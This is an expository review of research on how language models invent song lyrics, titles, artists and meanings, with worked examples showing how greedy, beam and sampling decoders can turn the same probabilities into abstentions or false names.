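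A model may also invent an answer when it fails to refuse a request. Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku refused nearly every request in the study, but when the researchers asked for Korean songs in Chinese, it refused only 28% of the time. Its answers shared almost no wording with the real lyrics, and Chen and colleagues conclude that the model was making up its own.

They attribute the gap between languages partly to models generally inventing more outside English and partly to uneven copyright protection. Models probably invent more in other languages largely because there is less training text in those languages. A Korean hit may appear on far fewer of the web pages a model learns from than "Bohemian Rhapsody" does, even if it is just as famous at home. The study can't separate the effect of language from that of how often a song appears in the training text. It also covers only hits, so the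 English figures may be too low for lesser-known songs.

### Errors when the prompt supplies the names

Models sometimes get titles and artists wrong even when the prompt includes the correct ones. In *Biases in LLM-Generated Musical Taste Profiles for Recommendation*, Sguerra, Epure and colleagues (2025) used Llama 3.2, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, at a temperature of 0.8, to describe the musical taste of 64 employees of the streaming service Deezer. For each profile, the prompt listed 15 tracks the person had played, usually with the artist, year and genre. Each participant rated 12 profiles of their own taste and five of other people's.

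One participant complained that many profiles contained "track names that don't exist or were misattributed to the wrong artist", and that longer and more detailed profiles had more of these errors. Another said a profile had described the electronic group Whomadewho as a rock band. The researchers didn't check the complaints or count the errors, so the study gives no error rate. It does suggest that readers' preferences might help such errors persist. Participants gave the highest ratings to Llama's profiles, which were the longest, at 638 characters on average against Gemini's 396, and often named artists and tracks although the prompt discouraged it. Some participants said they liked seeing the names.

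In a profile printed in the paper, DeepSeek-R1 shortened the title of a listed track, "This is a Mood" by Franc Moody, to "Mood". Searching for that title would probably lead a reader to a different song. The list itself also wrongly credited Calvin Harris with an instrumental cover of one of his own hits, although the track's title identified it as a song Harris had made famous. A model that repeated this credit would be copying an error from the list, not confabulating.

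The user may also supply something false. In *MISHAP-Bench*, Soi, Segalini and colleagues (2026) tested ten models that take both sound and text as input. They used 1,000 clips each of music, speech and other sounds, and wrote four misleading questions for every clip, 12,000 in all. Half of the questions are about the clip itself, such as how many drum hits are audible in a recording of guitar playing. The other half are about outside facts. Some of these assume something untrue or cite a source that doesn't exist, such as the "Mridangam Rhythm Atlas", named after a South Indian drum. Others ask for details that nobody could work out from the sound, such as who made the recording.

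All ten models made unsupported claims most often about music and least often about speech. Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, released in August 2026 and the newest of the ten, made them in 54.4% of its answers about music, 40.4% about other sounds and 14.7% about speech. The older Qwen2.5-Omni made them in 47.6% of its answers about music, and MiMo-Audio in 86.0%. On questions about outside facts, every model accepted false premises most often when the subject was music, and most models were also least likely to answer "I don't know" on that subject.

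Soi and colleagues tentatively suggest that speech may be easier because it contains words that a model can check a question against. If a question says that a speaker never mentions William and the speaker does, the words in the clip contradict the question, but a guitar recording has no words that identify the instrument. This explanation fits the questions about the clip better than those about outside facts. On questions about outside facts, Gemini still did worst in music (35.2%), but it did slightly worse in speech (19.9%) than in other sounds (18.3%).

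The questions about a recording's origin are the closest to attribution. Across all three kinds of sound, Gemini stated an origin it could not have known in 34.2% of its answers, compared with 1.4% for Qwen2.5-Omni. On questions with false premises, Qwen2.5-Omni did worse, accepting or building on unsupported claims in 54.6% of its answers, compared with 25.8% for Gemini. The two models have almost the same overall rate, 36.1% and 36.5%, but which one is more reliable would depend on whether a user asks who recorded a song or why it won an award it never received.

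These rates don't apply to ordinary use. Soi and colleagues designed every question to provoke an unsupported answer, but people who ask about a song usually have the title right. Some of the music clips are recordings of drum strokes, which few people would ask a chatbot to explain.

### Why the rates cannot be averaged

These figures should not be combined into a single rate of false references, because the studies would score the same answer differently. Suppose a model is given a song by Big Bill Broonzy, as audio or text, and has to say who performed it.

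| Model's answer | Exact match (Guo and colleagues) | SHI (Adewumi and colleagues) | Written rules of the judge (Soi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Big Bill Broonzy" | Right | Correct | Unsupported, if the sound cannot establish the name |
| "Muddy Waters" | Wrong | Incorrect | Unsupported |
| "Probably Muddy Waters" | Wrong | Incorrect or unknown | Acceptable |
| "I can't tell" | Wrong | Unknown | Acceptable |

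Soi and colleagues use a language model as the judge, and it agreed with human annotators on 90.1% of answers. They instruct it to accept any guess about a recording's origin if the tested model labels it as a guess, and to reject a performer's name stated as fact when the sound can't establish it. A lucky correct guess may therefore count against the tested model. These rules suit a test of whether a model has grounds for its claims, but they don't measure how often the name is right.

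Studies differ just as much in how they count refusals. Chen and colleagues drop them from the calculation, while Adewumi and colleagues keep them in the total. LLaMA 2 also returned many blank answers in the book test, including 229 of 306 for *Pride and Prejudice*. The researchers asked again with new wording, up to three attempts in all, which cut the blanks to 54. They counted the remaining blanks as unknown, so the model would have scored differently with only one attempt.

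Matching rules add further noise, even within a study. When GPT-4o marked the lyrics, it ignored comma differences in a French song but counted as invented a Chinese line that repeated the opening of a real line with one extra character in brackets. It calculated the score as a share of all the lines in one example and of the distinct lines in another. When people marked 100 of the same answers, their scores correlated at 0.85 with GPT-4o's, so the large gaps between languages are probably real, but small differences between models may not be.

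Some popular scores hardly change when an answer is false. Lin, Freeman and Thickstun (2026), in *Assessing Factual Music Comprehension in Large Audio Language Models*, examined scores that measure how closely an answer resembles a reference text. They asked eight models about pieces of music, then repeated the questions with each recording swapped for a random one. Music Flamingo's BERTScore, which has a maximum of 1, went from 0.880 to 0.875. One older model, LTU-AS, scored slightly higher with the wrong music. The researchers also had GPT-4.1-mini rewrite the reference answers, once to keep the meaning and once to change it with as few edits as possible. The false versions scored 0.961, slightly above the 0.958 for the true ones. An explanation that replaced one artist with another would be a false version of this kind.

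Lin and colleagues propose asking a model for one fact at a time, such as the composer, then extracting the names from its answer and comparing them with the correct label. The models they tested on composers scored substantially higher with the right recording than with a random one, so the method measures what it should. However, it gives partial credit for hedging. A model that called a pop song "pop/soft rock" earned 0.67 out of 1 because it had given the right genre and a wrong one.

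Individual cases can't be used to estimate how often models get titles and artists wrong. The newspapers' summer reading list of 2025 became known because so many of its books did not exist, and we can't tell from it how many other lists were accurate. A usable rate would require checking every title and name in the answers to a random sample of ordinary requests, which none of these studies did.

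Soi and colleagues ran each model with its developer's settings, which meant greedy decoding for six of the ten and sampling for the other four, so differences between the models include any effect of the decoder. They also tried changing how eight of the models choose tokens. One method compares each token's score with and without the sound and favours the tokens that the sound makes more likely. It lowered Kimi-Audio's rate of unsupported answers about music from 66.4% to 45.2%, but raised Step-Audio 2 mini's from 83.0% to 83.6%.

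## How a model makes up a meaning

A model can often correctly guess a song's subject from its title and the artist's name alone. Someone who has never heard Kanye West's "Praise God" could guess that it is about religion. A plausible meaning is therefore weak evidence that the model has learned about the song itself, and this kind of guess goes wrong when a title is misleading.

### Themes guessed from titles

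In the master's thesis *Chats, Agents and Lyrics*, MacGregor-Hastie (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two versions of ChatGPT that OpenAI has since replaced, on 100 songs. The songs, mostly by famous acts, came from Songfacts, a website about the stories behind songs. They covered ten of the site's themes: love, heartache, friendship, cheating, depression, death, drugs, loneliness, sex and religion. Each theme had five older songs and five newer ones, with 2021 as the dividing line. MacGregor-Hastie assumed that ChatGPT's training text ended in September 2021 and so would not include the newer songs.

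ChatGPT received each song once with only its title and artist, and once with the lyrics as well. In the main test it had to choose one of the ten themes.

| Information given | Version | Older songs matched (of 50) | Newer songs matched (of 50) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Title and artist | GPT-3.5 | 29 | 21 |
| Title and artist | GPT-4 | 29 | 23 |
| Title, artist and lyrics | GPT-3.5 | 29 | 31 |
| Title, artist and lyrics | GPT-4 | 28 | 28 |

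These counts include a few near matches. Picking themes at random would give about five exact matches in 50, so ChatGPT did far better than chance on the newer songs even without lyrics. Adding the lyrics helped only with the newer songs, perhaps because ChatGPT had learned something about the older ones in training. But without lyrics, GPT-3.5 got only eight more matches on the older songs than on the newer ones, and GPT-4 only six more, which could be chance.

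In another test, ChatGPT could name any theme. Given only the title and artist, each version named the exact Songfacts theme for six of the 100 songs. Three of GPT-4's six were newer songs: "Praise God", Billie Eilish's "Never Felt So Alone" and Miley Cyrus's "Muddy Feet". The first two titles almost state their themes, but "Muddy Feet" doesn't suggest its theme, cheating. MacGregor-Hastie thinks GPT-4 may have guessed it from Cyrus's earlier songs about broken relationships.

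Another possible explanation is that a model recognised the theme of one title and applied it to the others. MacGregor-Hastie opened a separate chat for each theme and listed its ten songs together, so "Muddy Feet" appeared in the same list as Amy Winehouse's "Between the Cheats". Listing the songs together might have raised every figure in the table.

Guessing from an artist's reputation can also fail. Songfacts lists Ed Sheeran's "Bad Habits" under drugs, but GPT-4 chose love when given only the title and artist. MacGregor-Hastie suggests that Sheeran's reputation for ballads led to the error. The thesis's accuracy figures imply that GPT-4 chose love for about 30 of the 100 songs in this test, and that about six of those answers were right. Love is a sensible default for pop songs, but the prompt also used "Love" as its sample answer, which may have encouraged the choice.

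A mismatch with Songfacts doesn't prove that a meaning is wrong. Songfacts lists several themes for some songs, and MacGregor-Hastie kept only one for each. For example, Frank Sinatra's "All of Me" counted as a song about heartache, so GPT-3.5 was marked wrong for choosing love, though the song describes a one-sided love affair.

The scoring had a similar problem. It turned each theme word into a list of numbers and calculated how closely the two lists pointed in the same direction:

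similarity = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a and b are the lists for ChatGPT's word and the Songfacts word, and identical words score 1. "Heartbreak" scored only 0.85 against "heartache", so it wasn't an exact match. Any answer at or below 0.60 counted as a different interpretation. This scoring penalises a model for using its own words. When ChatGPT could use its own word instead of one from the fixed list of words, exact matches from titles and artists fell from 47 to 16 for GPT-3.5, but only from 49 to 47 for GPT-4. MacGregor-Hastie suggests that GPT-4 had learned more about the songs. But the two versions did almost equally well with the fixed list, so GPT-3.5 may just have used its own words more often.

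ChatGPT may also have known some of the newer songs. "Bad Habits" and "Praise God" came out in the summer of 2021, before the assumed end of training, and OpenAI could have added later text before MacGregor-Hastie submitted the thesis in March 2024. ChatGPT also gave only one answer per prompt for each song, so we can't tell from the experiment whether it would have given the same theme twice.

### Sayings that nobody says

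A model that can work out a theme from a real title can do the same with a newly invented phrase. In April 2025, people found that Google would explain made-up idioms if they searched for one followed by the word "meaning". The explanations came from AI Overviews, the AI-written answers above Google's search results. Engadget's *You can trick Google's AI Overviews into explaining made-up idioms* gives the best-known case, "You can't lick a badger twice", which Google explained as meaning that you can't deceive someone a second time after they have been tricked once. Belshaw, in *You can't lick a badger twice*, says that probably nobody had said the sentence before that month.

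Searching for the "meaning" of a phrase implies that the phrase is a real saying, and the AI Overviews responded as if it were. Zwicky (2025), in *Hallucinated proverbs*, quotes Brian Barrett of *Wired*, who found that they would confirm that gibberish was a real saying and explain how it arose. For the badger phrase, Google said the animal probably came from badger baiting, a blood sport. Kyle Orland of *Ars Technica*, in *Google search's made-up AI explanations for sayings no one ever said* (2025), suspected that Google had invented the sport too, but it turned out to be real. The sport makes the origin more convincing but doesn't support it, because there was no old saying to explain.

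Orland also partly defends Google, calling the explanation "a workable interpretation". If a friend asked what the badger sentence might mean, most people would probably try something similar, since the sentence resembles "Fool me once, shame on you". The explanation is a fair reading of the words, but Google was wrong to claim that the phrase is an established saying and that it has this history. Google could have avoided both errors by saying that it couldn't find the saying but that the words might mean this.

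The defence works less well for some of Engadget's own inventions. Google took "You can't golf without a fish" to mean that you can't play without the right equipment, specifically a ball, which "might be seen as a 'fish' due to its shape". A golf ball isn't shaped like a fish, but Google invented a resemblance to make the fish something that golfers need.

Google's answers could also include links that had nothing to do with the saying. The programmer Simon Willison made up "A swan won't prevent a hurricane" and received an explanation in which the swan stood for something small and harmless and the hurricane for something overwhelming. Below it were links to a page about Hurricane Milton and a 2014 article called "Coping with Black Swans", a term for rare, unforeseen events. Both pages shared words with the phrase, but neither was about a saying. A reader who didn't open the links might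 well take them as support for the explanation.

Someone who asks what a nonexistent song means makes the same kind of assumption, and a model could answer with an equally fair reading of the title.

### What the lyrics can support

Lyrics give a model more to work with than a title does, but people's explanations of songs often rely on facts from elsewhere. In *Break it Down for Me*, Sterckx, Naradowsky and colleagues (2017) studied Genius, a website where users explain lines of songs. They collected 803,720 pairs of lyrics and explanations in English and checked a sample of 2,000. About 34.8% of the explanations in the sample needed no outside context. These mostly put slang or an image into plain words, such as explaining that "cabbage" means money. The other 65.2% used background knowledge. For example, one user explained a line about a break-up by writing that the song described the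 end of the artist's relationship with a girlfriend called Esther. A model can't get that name from the line, so it has to recall it from training, leave it out or make one up.

The 34.8% reflects what Genius users chose to write, and the site rewards them with points for good explanations. It doesn't mean lyrics contain only a third of a song's meaning. A careful writer could explain many songs from the words alone. But a model that imitates these explanations will tend to add background, even when it has none.

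One system that Sterckx and colleagues tested explained a lyric by finding the most similar lyric in its collection and repeating that lyric's explanation. Given a line about dreaming of money, it answered with a sentence about London gangsters with whom "the kid" had become involved, background that apparently belonged to another song. Crowd workers gave this system 3.93 out of 5 for fluency, the same as the human explanations, and 2.98 for information, compared with 3.53 for the human explanations. These ratings are weak evidence because the workers found the task difficult and agreement between them was only 0.05 for fluency and 0.07 for information, on a scale where 0 is chance.

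In *Interpreting Song Lyrics with an Audio-Informed Pre-trained Language Model*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2022) used listeners' comments from SongMeanings.com to train BART-fusion, a model that interprets whole songs from their lyrics and audio. For Avril Lavigne's "Take Me Away", BART-fusion wrote that a girl loves a boy but "doesn't want to ruin the friendship". The lyrics describe pain, confusion and things left unsaid, but no friendship. A version given only the lyrics called the song "one of my favorites on the album". Its input didn't mention an album, and a model has no favourites, but listeners often write such comments.

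Zhang, Jiang and colleagues scored the models mainly by counting the words and phrases that each interpretation shared with a listener's comment. BART-fusion scored up to 46.7 for single words, compared with 44.8 for the version without audio. The comment on "Take Me Away" also described a secret crush, so a model would score higher for making the same guess even if Lavigne had meant something else. The researchers admit that some interpretations were "only superficially correct" on complex subjects such as religion.

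The choice of training comments may also have discouraged the models from admitting that they didn't know what a song meant. The researchers removed all comments shorter than 256 characters because they found most of them meaningless. This would have removed a comment such as "I have no idea what this song means", so the models saw few examples of that answer.

### Prompts that ask for names

Sometimes the prompt itself requires facts that the lyrics don't contain. Kang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Foundation Models on Exceptional Cases*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro the lyrics of English songs and asked for a description. In two of their three prompts, they also told the model to "Include the possible song title and artist name in the description". They added this because many of the human-written descriptions they used for comparison included information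 that wasn't in the lyrics, such as interviews and messages to fans.

The word "possible" allows for a guess, but the rest of the prompt makes it hard to express doubt. The model has to write only the description, and the example in the prompt begins by stating as fact that "Honeymoon Avenue" is by Ariana Grande. Some of the songs came out between January and April 2024, after the models' training. A model could often find such a song's title in the chorus, but it would usually have to guess the artist.

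Kang and colleagues compared the answers with the human descriptions by counting shared words. On the newer songs, asking for names as well raised GPT-4o's recall (the share of the human description's words that appeared in its answer) from 0.117 to 0.240. Its precision (the share of its own words that appeared in the human description) fell from 0.383 to 0.335. The overall score rose from 0.163 to 0.252, so the second prompt was better by this measure. But a wrong artist's name hardly affects this kind of score, and the researchers didn't count false names, so we can't tell how often the models invented one.

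Having the lyrics didn't guarantee a correct reading either. One song was about getting through hard times with loved ones, according to the human description, but GPT-4o described a troubled relationship and addictive emotions. With the second prompt, GPT-4o scored 0.247 on songs from before the end of its training, which it could have known. Its descriptions of these songs were no closer overall to the human ones than its descriptions of new songs, as in MacGregor-Hastie's test with lyrics.

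### From a wrong title to a fitting story

The order in which a model writes its answer also affects the meaning it gives. Once it has written the title "Package Delivery Blues", it is likely to say the song tells a story about a driver.

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, showed that an early error can lead a model to make claims that it would otherwise reject. Of their three tests, the one most like naming a song's artist asked whether any US senator had represented a certain state and attended a certain college. The test had 500 questions, and the correct answer was always no. ChatGPT, then running on GPT-3.5, answered 153 wrongly and GPT-4 answered 435 wrongly, each time naming a senator who supposedly fitted.

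The researchers then asked about that senator in a new chat. ChatGPT rejected its own claim in 98 of the 153 cases, and GPT-4 in 323 of the 435. For example, GPT-4 first gave the University of Pennsylvania as the alma mater of John P. Hale of New Hampshire, but correctly gave Bowdoin College when asked separately. Averaged over this test and two others, on prime numbers and flight connections, ChatGPT rejected 67% of its false claims and GPT-4 87%.

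Zhang, Press and colleagues call these claims snowballed hallucinations. Both models began more than 95% of their answers with "Yes" or "No" and only then gave reasons for it. When the researchers told them to think step by step, both models answered every senator question correctly. But GPT-4 still made some errors on the other two tests, and about 95% of those errors included a snowballed claim.

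These experiments used greedy decoding. Sampling at temperatures of 0.6 and 0.9 made little difference, and GPT-4 still got 423 of the 500 senator questions wrong at both settings. The researchers thought beam search might help, because it could keep a partial answer that didn't start with the wrong word, but they couldn't try it because OpenAI's interface didn't offer it.

In the senator test, GPT-4 contradicted what it had learned about where Hale studied. No model can have learned the plot of a song that doesn't exist, so the driver's story had no such knowledge to contradict, and asking about it separately might not expose it. The claim that the song exists is closer to the senator case, because a model might reject the title if someone asked about it in a new chat.

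In a later study, *Reliability Scales Inversely*, Chakrabarti (2026) found a similar pattern in longer answers. The study had open models write about a wide range of topics, then used Anthropic's Claude with web search to split the answers into claims and check each one. The table shows how often a claim was unsupported, depending on the claim before it. It covers only answers that contained both supported and unsupported claims, which reduces the effect of topics a model knew nothing about.

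| Size of Qwen3 model (parameters) | Unsupported after a supported claim | Unsupported after an unsupported claim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 74% | 80% | 1.08 |
| 1.7 billion | 48% | 68% | 1.40 |
| 4 billion | 39% | 60% | 1.54 |
| 8 billion | 29% | 50% | 1.71 |

Larger models made fewer errors, but an error raised the risk of another more than it did in smaller models. Part of the rise in the ratio is arithmetic, since a model that already fails 74% of the time can't have a ratio above 1.35. But the gap in percentage points also grew, from 6 to 21.

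The table alone doesn't prove that one error causes the next. Neighbouring claims often concern the same detail, so a model that doesn't know a song's origin may get both its date and its place wrong. So Chakrabarti also intervened while the models were writing. After the first unsupported claim, a program compared each model's probabilities with those of a larger model. Where the two differed strongly, it reduced the chance of tokens on which the disagreement was far from its average. This cut later unsupported claims by 35% to 74%. Some of the improvement may have come from the larger model's knowledge, since its probabilities guided the changes.

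The effect didn't depend on random sampling. In a smaller test of 32 prompts, the ratio ranged from 1.43 to 2.14 under greedy decoding, compared with 1.07 to 1.80 at a temperature of 1. The later errors in a chain also looked less uncertain. Chakrabarti found that the meaning varied 28% to 34% less across alternative samples for these errors than for the first. None of the prompts specifically tested explanations of songs, and the models ran without the extended reasoning that many newer systems use before answering.

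Longer reasoning gives a model more chances to correct an early error, but it can also reinforce the error. *Auditing Meta-Cognitive Hallucinations in Reasoning Large Language Models* (2025) reports that when reasoning models reflected on a false claim, they sometimes repeated it with more confidence.

A false claim may also be harder to catch once it is part of a story. *The Hallucination Snowball* (2026) followed false claims through four writing stages, each handled by a language model. GPT-4o's ability to detect them fell by 21.1 percentage points over the four stages. A check after the first stage, when the claims were still bare numbers that could be compared with reference values, caught 75.4% of them. A song title, though not a number, is also easier to look up by itself than to question inside a convincing story about a delivery driver.

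## How greedy, beam and sampling decoders choose a name

A decoder is the rule that turns a model's probabilities into text, so two decoders can produce different names from the same probabilities.

Suppose a user asks who recorded a song, and the correct answer is Ella Reed. For the first token of its answer, the model assigns a probability of 0.40 to "Joe", 0.35 to "Ella" and 0.25 to "I don't know" (in practice several tokens, but treated here as one). After "Joe", it assigns 0.40 to "Marsh", 0.35 to "Bell" and 0.25 to "Lane". After "Ella", it assigns 0.90 to "Reed" and 0.10 to "Stone". The probability of a complete answer is the product of the probabilities at each step.

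| Answer | Steps | Probability | Natural logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ella Reed | 0.35 × 0.90 | 0.315 | −1.16 |
| "I don't know" | 0.25 | 0.250 | −1.39 |
| Joe Marsh | 0.40 × 0.40 | 0.160 | −1.83 |
| Joe Bell | 0.40 × 0.35 | 0.140 | −1.97 |
| Joe Lane | 0.40 × 0.25 | 0.100 | −2.30 |
| Ella Stone | 0.35 × 0.10 | 0.035 | −3.35 |

### Greedy decoding and beam search

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, until that token is the one that marks the end of the text:

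tᵢ = the token v with the highest P(v | question, t₁, …, tᵢ₋₁)

In the example, greedy decoding picks "Joe" and then "Marsh". It will answer "Joe Marsh" every time, although that name has a probability of only 0.16, about half that of "Ella Reed". "Joe" wins the first step because its probability of 0.40 is the total for three different Joes, each less probable than "Ella Reed". Wiher, Meister and Cotterell (2022) point out in *On Decoding Strategies for Neural Text Generators* that greedy decoding is not guaranteed to find the most probable text, because it only makes the best choice at each step.

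Beam search keeps several partial texts at once. It scores each text by adding up the logarithms of its steps, which ranks texts in the same order as multiplying the probabilities:

score = log P(t₁ | question) + log P(t₂ | question, t₁) + … + log P(tₙ | question, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, set out the procedure for machine translation, and it works the same way for an answer to a question:

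1. Start with one empty text, which has a score of 0.
2. Extend every unfinished text with every token in the vocabulary, and add the logarithm of that token's probability to the score. Leave finished texts as they are.
3. Keep the k texts with the highest scores and drop the others. The number k is the width of the beam.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the text with the highest score is a finished one, and return it.

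With a beam of two, the first round keeps "Joe" (−0.92) and "Ella" (−1.05) and drops "I don't know" (−1.39). The second round extends both names, and the best result is "Ella Reed" at −1.16, a probability of 0.315. Beam search gets the right answer here because it kept "Ella" until the second round, when it could add the likely surname. But the abstention it dropped is a more probable answer than "Joe Marsh". Beam search with a beam of one is greedy decoding, as Wan, Liu and colleagues (2023) note in *Faithfulness-Aware Decoding Strategies for Abstractive Summarization*.

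Every extra token lowers the score, so beam search needs some correction if it is to compare short and long texts fairly. Murray and Chiang (2018), in *Correcting Length Bias in Neural Machine Translation*, list three in common use, where n is the number of tokens:

- Length normalisation: score / n
- Google's correction: score / [(5 + n)^α / (5 + 1)^α]
- Word reward: score + γn

The second comes from *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), which usually set α to 0.2, a mild correction. Developers tune both α and γ by experiment.

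These corrections can move a false name above an abstention. In the uncorrected example, "I don't know" ranks above "Joe Marsh". Length normalisation leaves "I don't know" at −1.39 but halves the score of "Joe Marsh" to −0.92, which puts the false name ahead. A word reward has the same effect once γ exceeds about 0.45, and Murray and Chiang's tuned values for translation ran from 0.35 to 1.20. Google's formula changes the scores less and keeps the abstention ahead even with α at 1. Ella Reed still comes first under all three, so the beam's answer doesn't change here, but it could for a song where no name stands out. The effect should be larger for a full explanation, which may run to 200 tokens when an abstention takes only a few.

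### Sampling

Plain sampling draws each token at random according to its probability. Over many runs, it produces "Ella Reed" 31.5% of the time, a wrong name 43.5% of the time and "I don't know" the remaining 25%.

Most systems that sample also adjust the probabilities first. Before a model has probabilities, it has a raw score z for each token, and the temperature T divides these scores:

P(v) = exp(z_v / T) / Σ exp(z_w / T)

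The sum runs over every token w in the vocabulary. Applying a temperature T has the same effect as raising each original probability to the power 1/T and rescaling the results to sum to 1. A temperature of 0.5 therefore squares the probabilities before rescaling. At the first step, 0.40, 0.35 and 0.25 become 0.16, 0.1225 and 0.0625, which rescale to 0.46 for "Joe", 0.36 for "Ella" and 0.18 for "I don't know". With the surname probabilities adjusted the same way, sampling gives the right name about 35% of the time, a wrong name 47% and "I don't know" 18%.

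Lowering the temperature further makes the results worse. At 0.2 the answer is right 32% of the time and wrong 62%, and as the temperature approaches zero, sampling approaches greedy decoding, which always returns Joe Marsh. This happens because temperature acts on one token at a time, so lowering it strengthens "Joe" even though three names share that token. A decoder that could square the probabilities of complete answers instead would be right 45% of the time, be wrong 26% and abstain 29%.

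Top-k sampling keeps only the k most probable tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. With k set to 2, the first step drops "I don't know", and 42% of the answers are right and 58% are wrong.

Top-p sampling varies the number of tokens it keeps. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, introduced it under the name nucleus sampling. It takes the smallest set V of most probable tokens that satisfies

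Σ P(v) ≥ p, summed over the tokens v in V

and divides each probability in the set by that sum. With p at 0.7, "Joe" and "Ella" together reach 0.75, so the decoder cuts off "I don't know". After "Joe" it keeps Marsh and Bell, and after "Ella" it keeps only Reed. The result is right about 47% of the time, wrong 53%, and never an abstention.

A threshold of 0.7 is low, since Holtzman and colleagues put the usual range at 0.9 and above. At 0.9, 35% of answers are right, 40% are wrong and 25% are still "I don't know". In general, top-p sampling removes an abstention whenever the combined probability of the more probable names reaches the threshold.

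Whether losing the abstentions is good depends on the penalty for a wrong name. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting points for wrong answers. With a one-point deduction, top-p sampling at 0.7 averages −0.07 and plain sampling −0.12. With a three-point deduction, plain sampling does better, averaging −0.99 against −1.13 for top-p sampling.

### The same probabilities with a different truth

Now suppose that Joe Bell recorded the song, and that all the model's probabilities stay as they were.

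| Decoder | "I don't know" | Right if the truth is Ella Reed | Right if the truth is Joe Bell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Beam of two | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Plain sampling | 25% | 31.5% | 14% |
| Temperature 0.5 | 18% | 35% | 16% |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 0% | 42% | 25% |
| Top-p, p = 0.7 | 0% | 47% | 25% |

Greedy decoding and beam search are now always wrong. A wider beam wouldn't help, because it would only find the most probable complete answer, Ella Reed, more reliably. Plain sampling gives the right name 14% of the time, but a user who asks once can't tell whether the name they got is right.

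A decoder can change which errors a model makes, but it can't supply a fact that the model lacks. It can turn abstentions into names, or make the model give one false name every time instead of varying among four. Freeman, Kicklighter and colleagues (2026) take this view of temperature in *Toward Epistemic Stability*. They accept that lowering it makes answers more repeatable, but not that it prevents errors caused by missing or outdated knowledge, so they don't count it as a way to reduce hallucinations. A decoder can also miss a fact that the model has learned. When the correct name was Ella Reed, the model ranked it first, but greedy decoding still answered "Joe Marsh".

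Beam search's success in that case was partly luck. Murray and Chiang describe a toy system that translates the French "un hélicoptère" one word at a time. It gives "a" a higher probability than "an", but the probability of "a" is split among "helicopter", "chopper" and "whirlybird", while "an" can only lead to "autogyro". The most probable complete translation is therefore the wrong one, "an autogyro". Greedy decoding avoids this error because it discards "an" at the first step. "Ella" has the same kind of advantage over "Joe". If the training data mentions many singers called Joe and few called Ella, "Reed" will be nearly certain after "Ella" whatever the song is. A search for the most probable name may thus favour artists with distinctive names, such as Big Bill Broonzy, over those who share a first name with many others.

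### Why beam search favours short, generic or repeated text

The most probable text is often a bad one. Stahlberg and Byrne showed this for a translation model with an exact search, which finds the most probable translation without trying every text by dropping any partial translation whose score falls below that of a finished one. The most probable German translation was empty for 51.8% of the 2,169 English sentences they tested. Beam search with a width of 10 never returned an empty translation, but only because it missed the most probable text for 57.7% of the sentences. On BLEU, a score from 0 to 100 for overlap with a human translation, beam search got 30.3 and exact search got 2.1.

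Widening the beam can make translations too short. When Murray and Chiang increased the width from 10 to 1,000 in a Russian–English system, the translations shrank from 90% of the correct length to 31%, and 37.3% of them were empty. A tuned reward for each added word brought their length back to 102%.

Short texts have an advantage because each added token multiplies the probability by a number below 1. *MAP's not dead yet* (Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel, 2023) shows that even a perfect model can give a bad text the highest probability when there are many good ways to answer and a few bad texts recur in the training data. Suppose a scientific paper could have 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, and a small share of the training examples contain one of ten bad texts instead. Each good abstract is so improbable that a bad text becomes the most probable one if the share is above about 8 in 10³⁰, though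 sampling would almost never produce a bad text at that share.

By the same reasoning, the most probable reply to a request for an explanation may be an abstention. Suppose a model says "I don't know" 5% of the time, always in the same words, and otherwise gives one of 1,000 equally likely explanations. Each explanation then has a probability of 0.095%. An exact search would always return "I don't know", and sampling would return it one time in twenty. Greedy decoding might never return it if most explanations open with the same word.

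Searching for the most probable reply works better when a question has a single short answer. Yoshida and colleagues did this for 1,000 requests with LLaMA-7B, a model not trained as an assistant. The most probable reply was empty for 70.7% of the requests, and most of the others were factual questions with one answer. For Alpaca and Guanaco, two versions trained to follow instructions, it was empty for 16% and 7.7%. Beam search therefore suits a request for an artist's name better than a request for a song's meaning, at least when the model knows the name.

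Beam search makes longer texts generic or repetitive. Holtzman and colleagues compared decoders by having GPT-2 Large, a 2019 OpenAI model, continue 5,000 web pages for up to 200 tokens. They counted a text as repetitive if it ended with the same phrase at least three times in a row.

| Source of the text | Repetitive texts |
|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 73.66% |
| Beam search, width 16 | 28.94% |
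| Top-p sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% |
| Plain sampling | 0.22% |
| People | 0.28% |

Each time a phrase recurs, the model gives it a higher probability of recurring again. Wider beams produced less repetition, but mostly because their texts were shorter.

Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that decoders that maximise probability produce bland text because people avoid stating the obvious. On this account, human writing keeps moving to less probable, more informative words, which these decoders avoid. In an explanation of a song, a phrase such as "a story of love and loss" suits thousands of songs, so a model can give it a high probability without knowing anything about this one. The phrase is also so vague that it is hard to prove false.

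These tendencies depend on the task. Wiher and colleagues found that GPT-2 repeated itself in at least 88% of stories when it used greedy decoding or beam search. In translations, summaries and conversational replies, no decoder produced repetition in more than 1% of texts. Beam search had no consistent effect on length across those three tasks. Stories averaged 287 tokens with a beam of five, 579 with plain sampling and 922 with greedy decoding. Explaining a song partly resembles both kinds of task, since the artist's name is fixed and the account of the meaning is fairly free.

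### Why one random draw can falsify a name

At most points in a sentence, several words are acceptable. A sampler can follow "The song" with "tells of", "describes" or "follows" and still introduce the same story. But only one name is right after "recorded by", unless several artists have recorded the song. The model's probabilities may be spread over many tokens in both places. This spread can mean that several words are acceptable or that the model hasn't learned the right name, and a standard decoder treats both cases alike.

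Cutting off unlikely tokens doesn't prevent invented names. It removes what Holtzman and colleagues call the unreliable tail, tens of thousands of tokens that are each improbable but together come up too often. Finlayson, Koller and colleagues (2023), in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, prove that a suitable threshold can guarantee that every sampled token has a true probability above zero. The true probability is the token's probability in actual language use, so the guarantee only means that the token could occur at that point. "Joe" can follow "recorded by", so it meets this condition even if nobody called Joe recorded the song.

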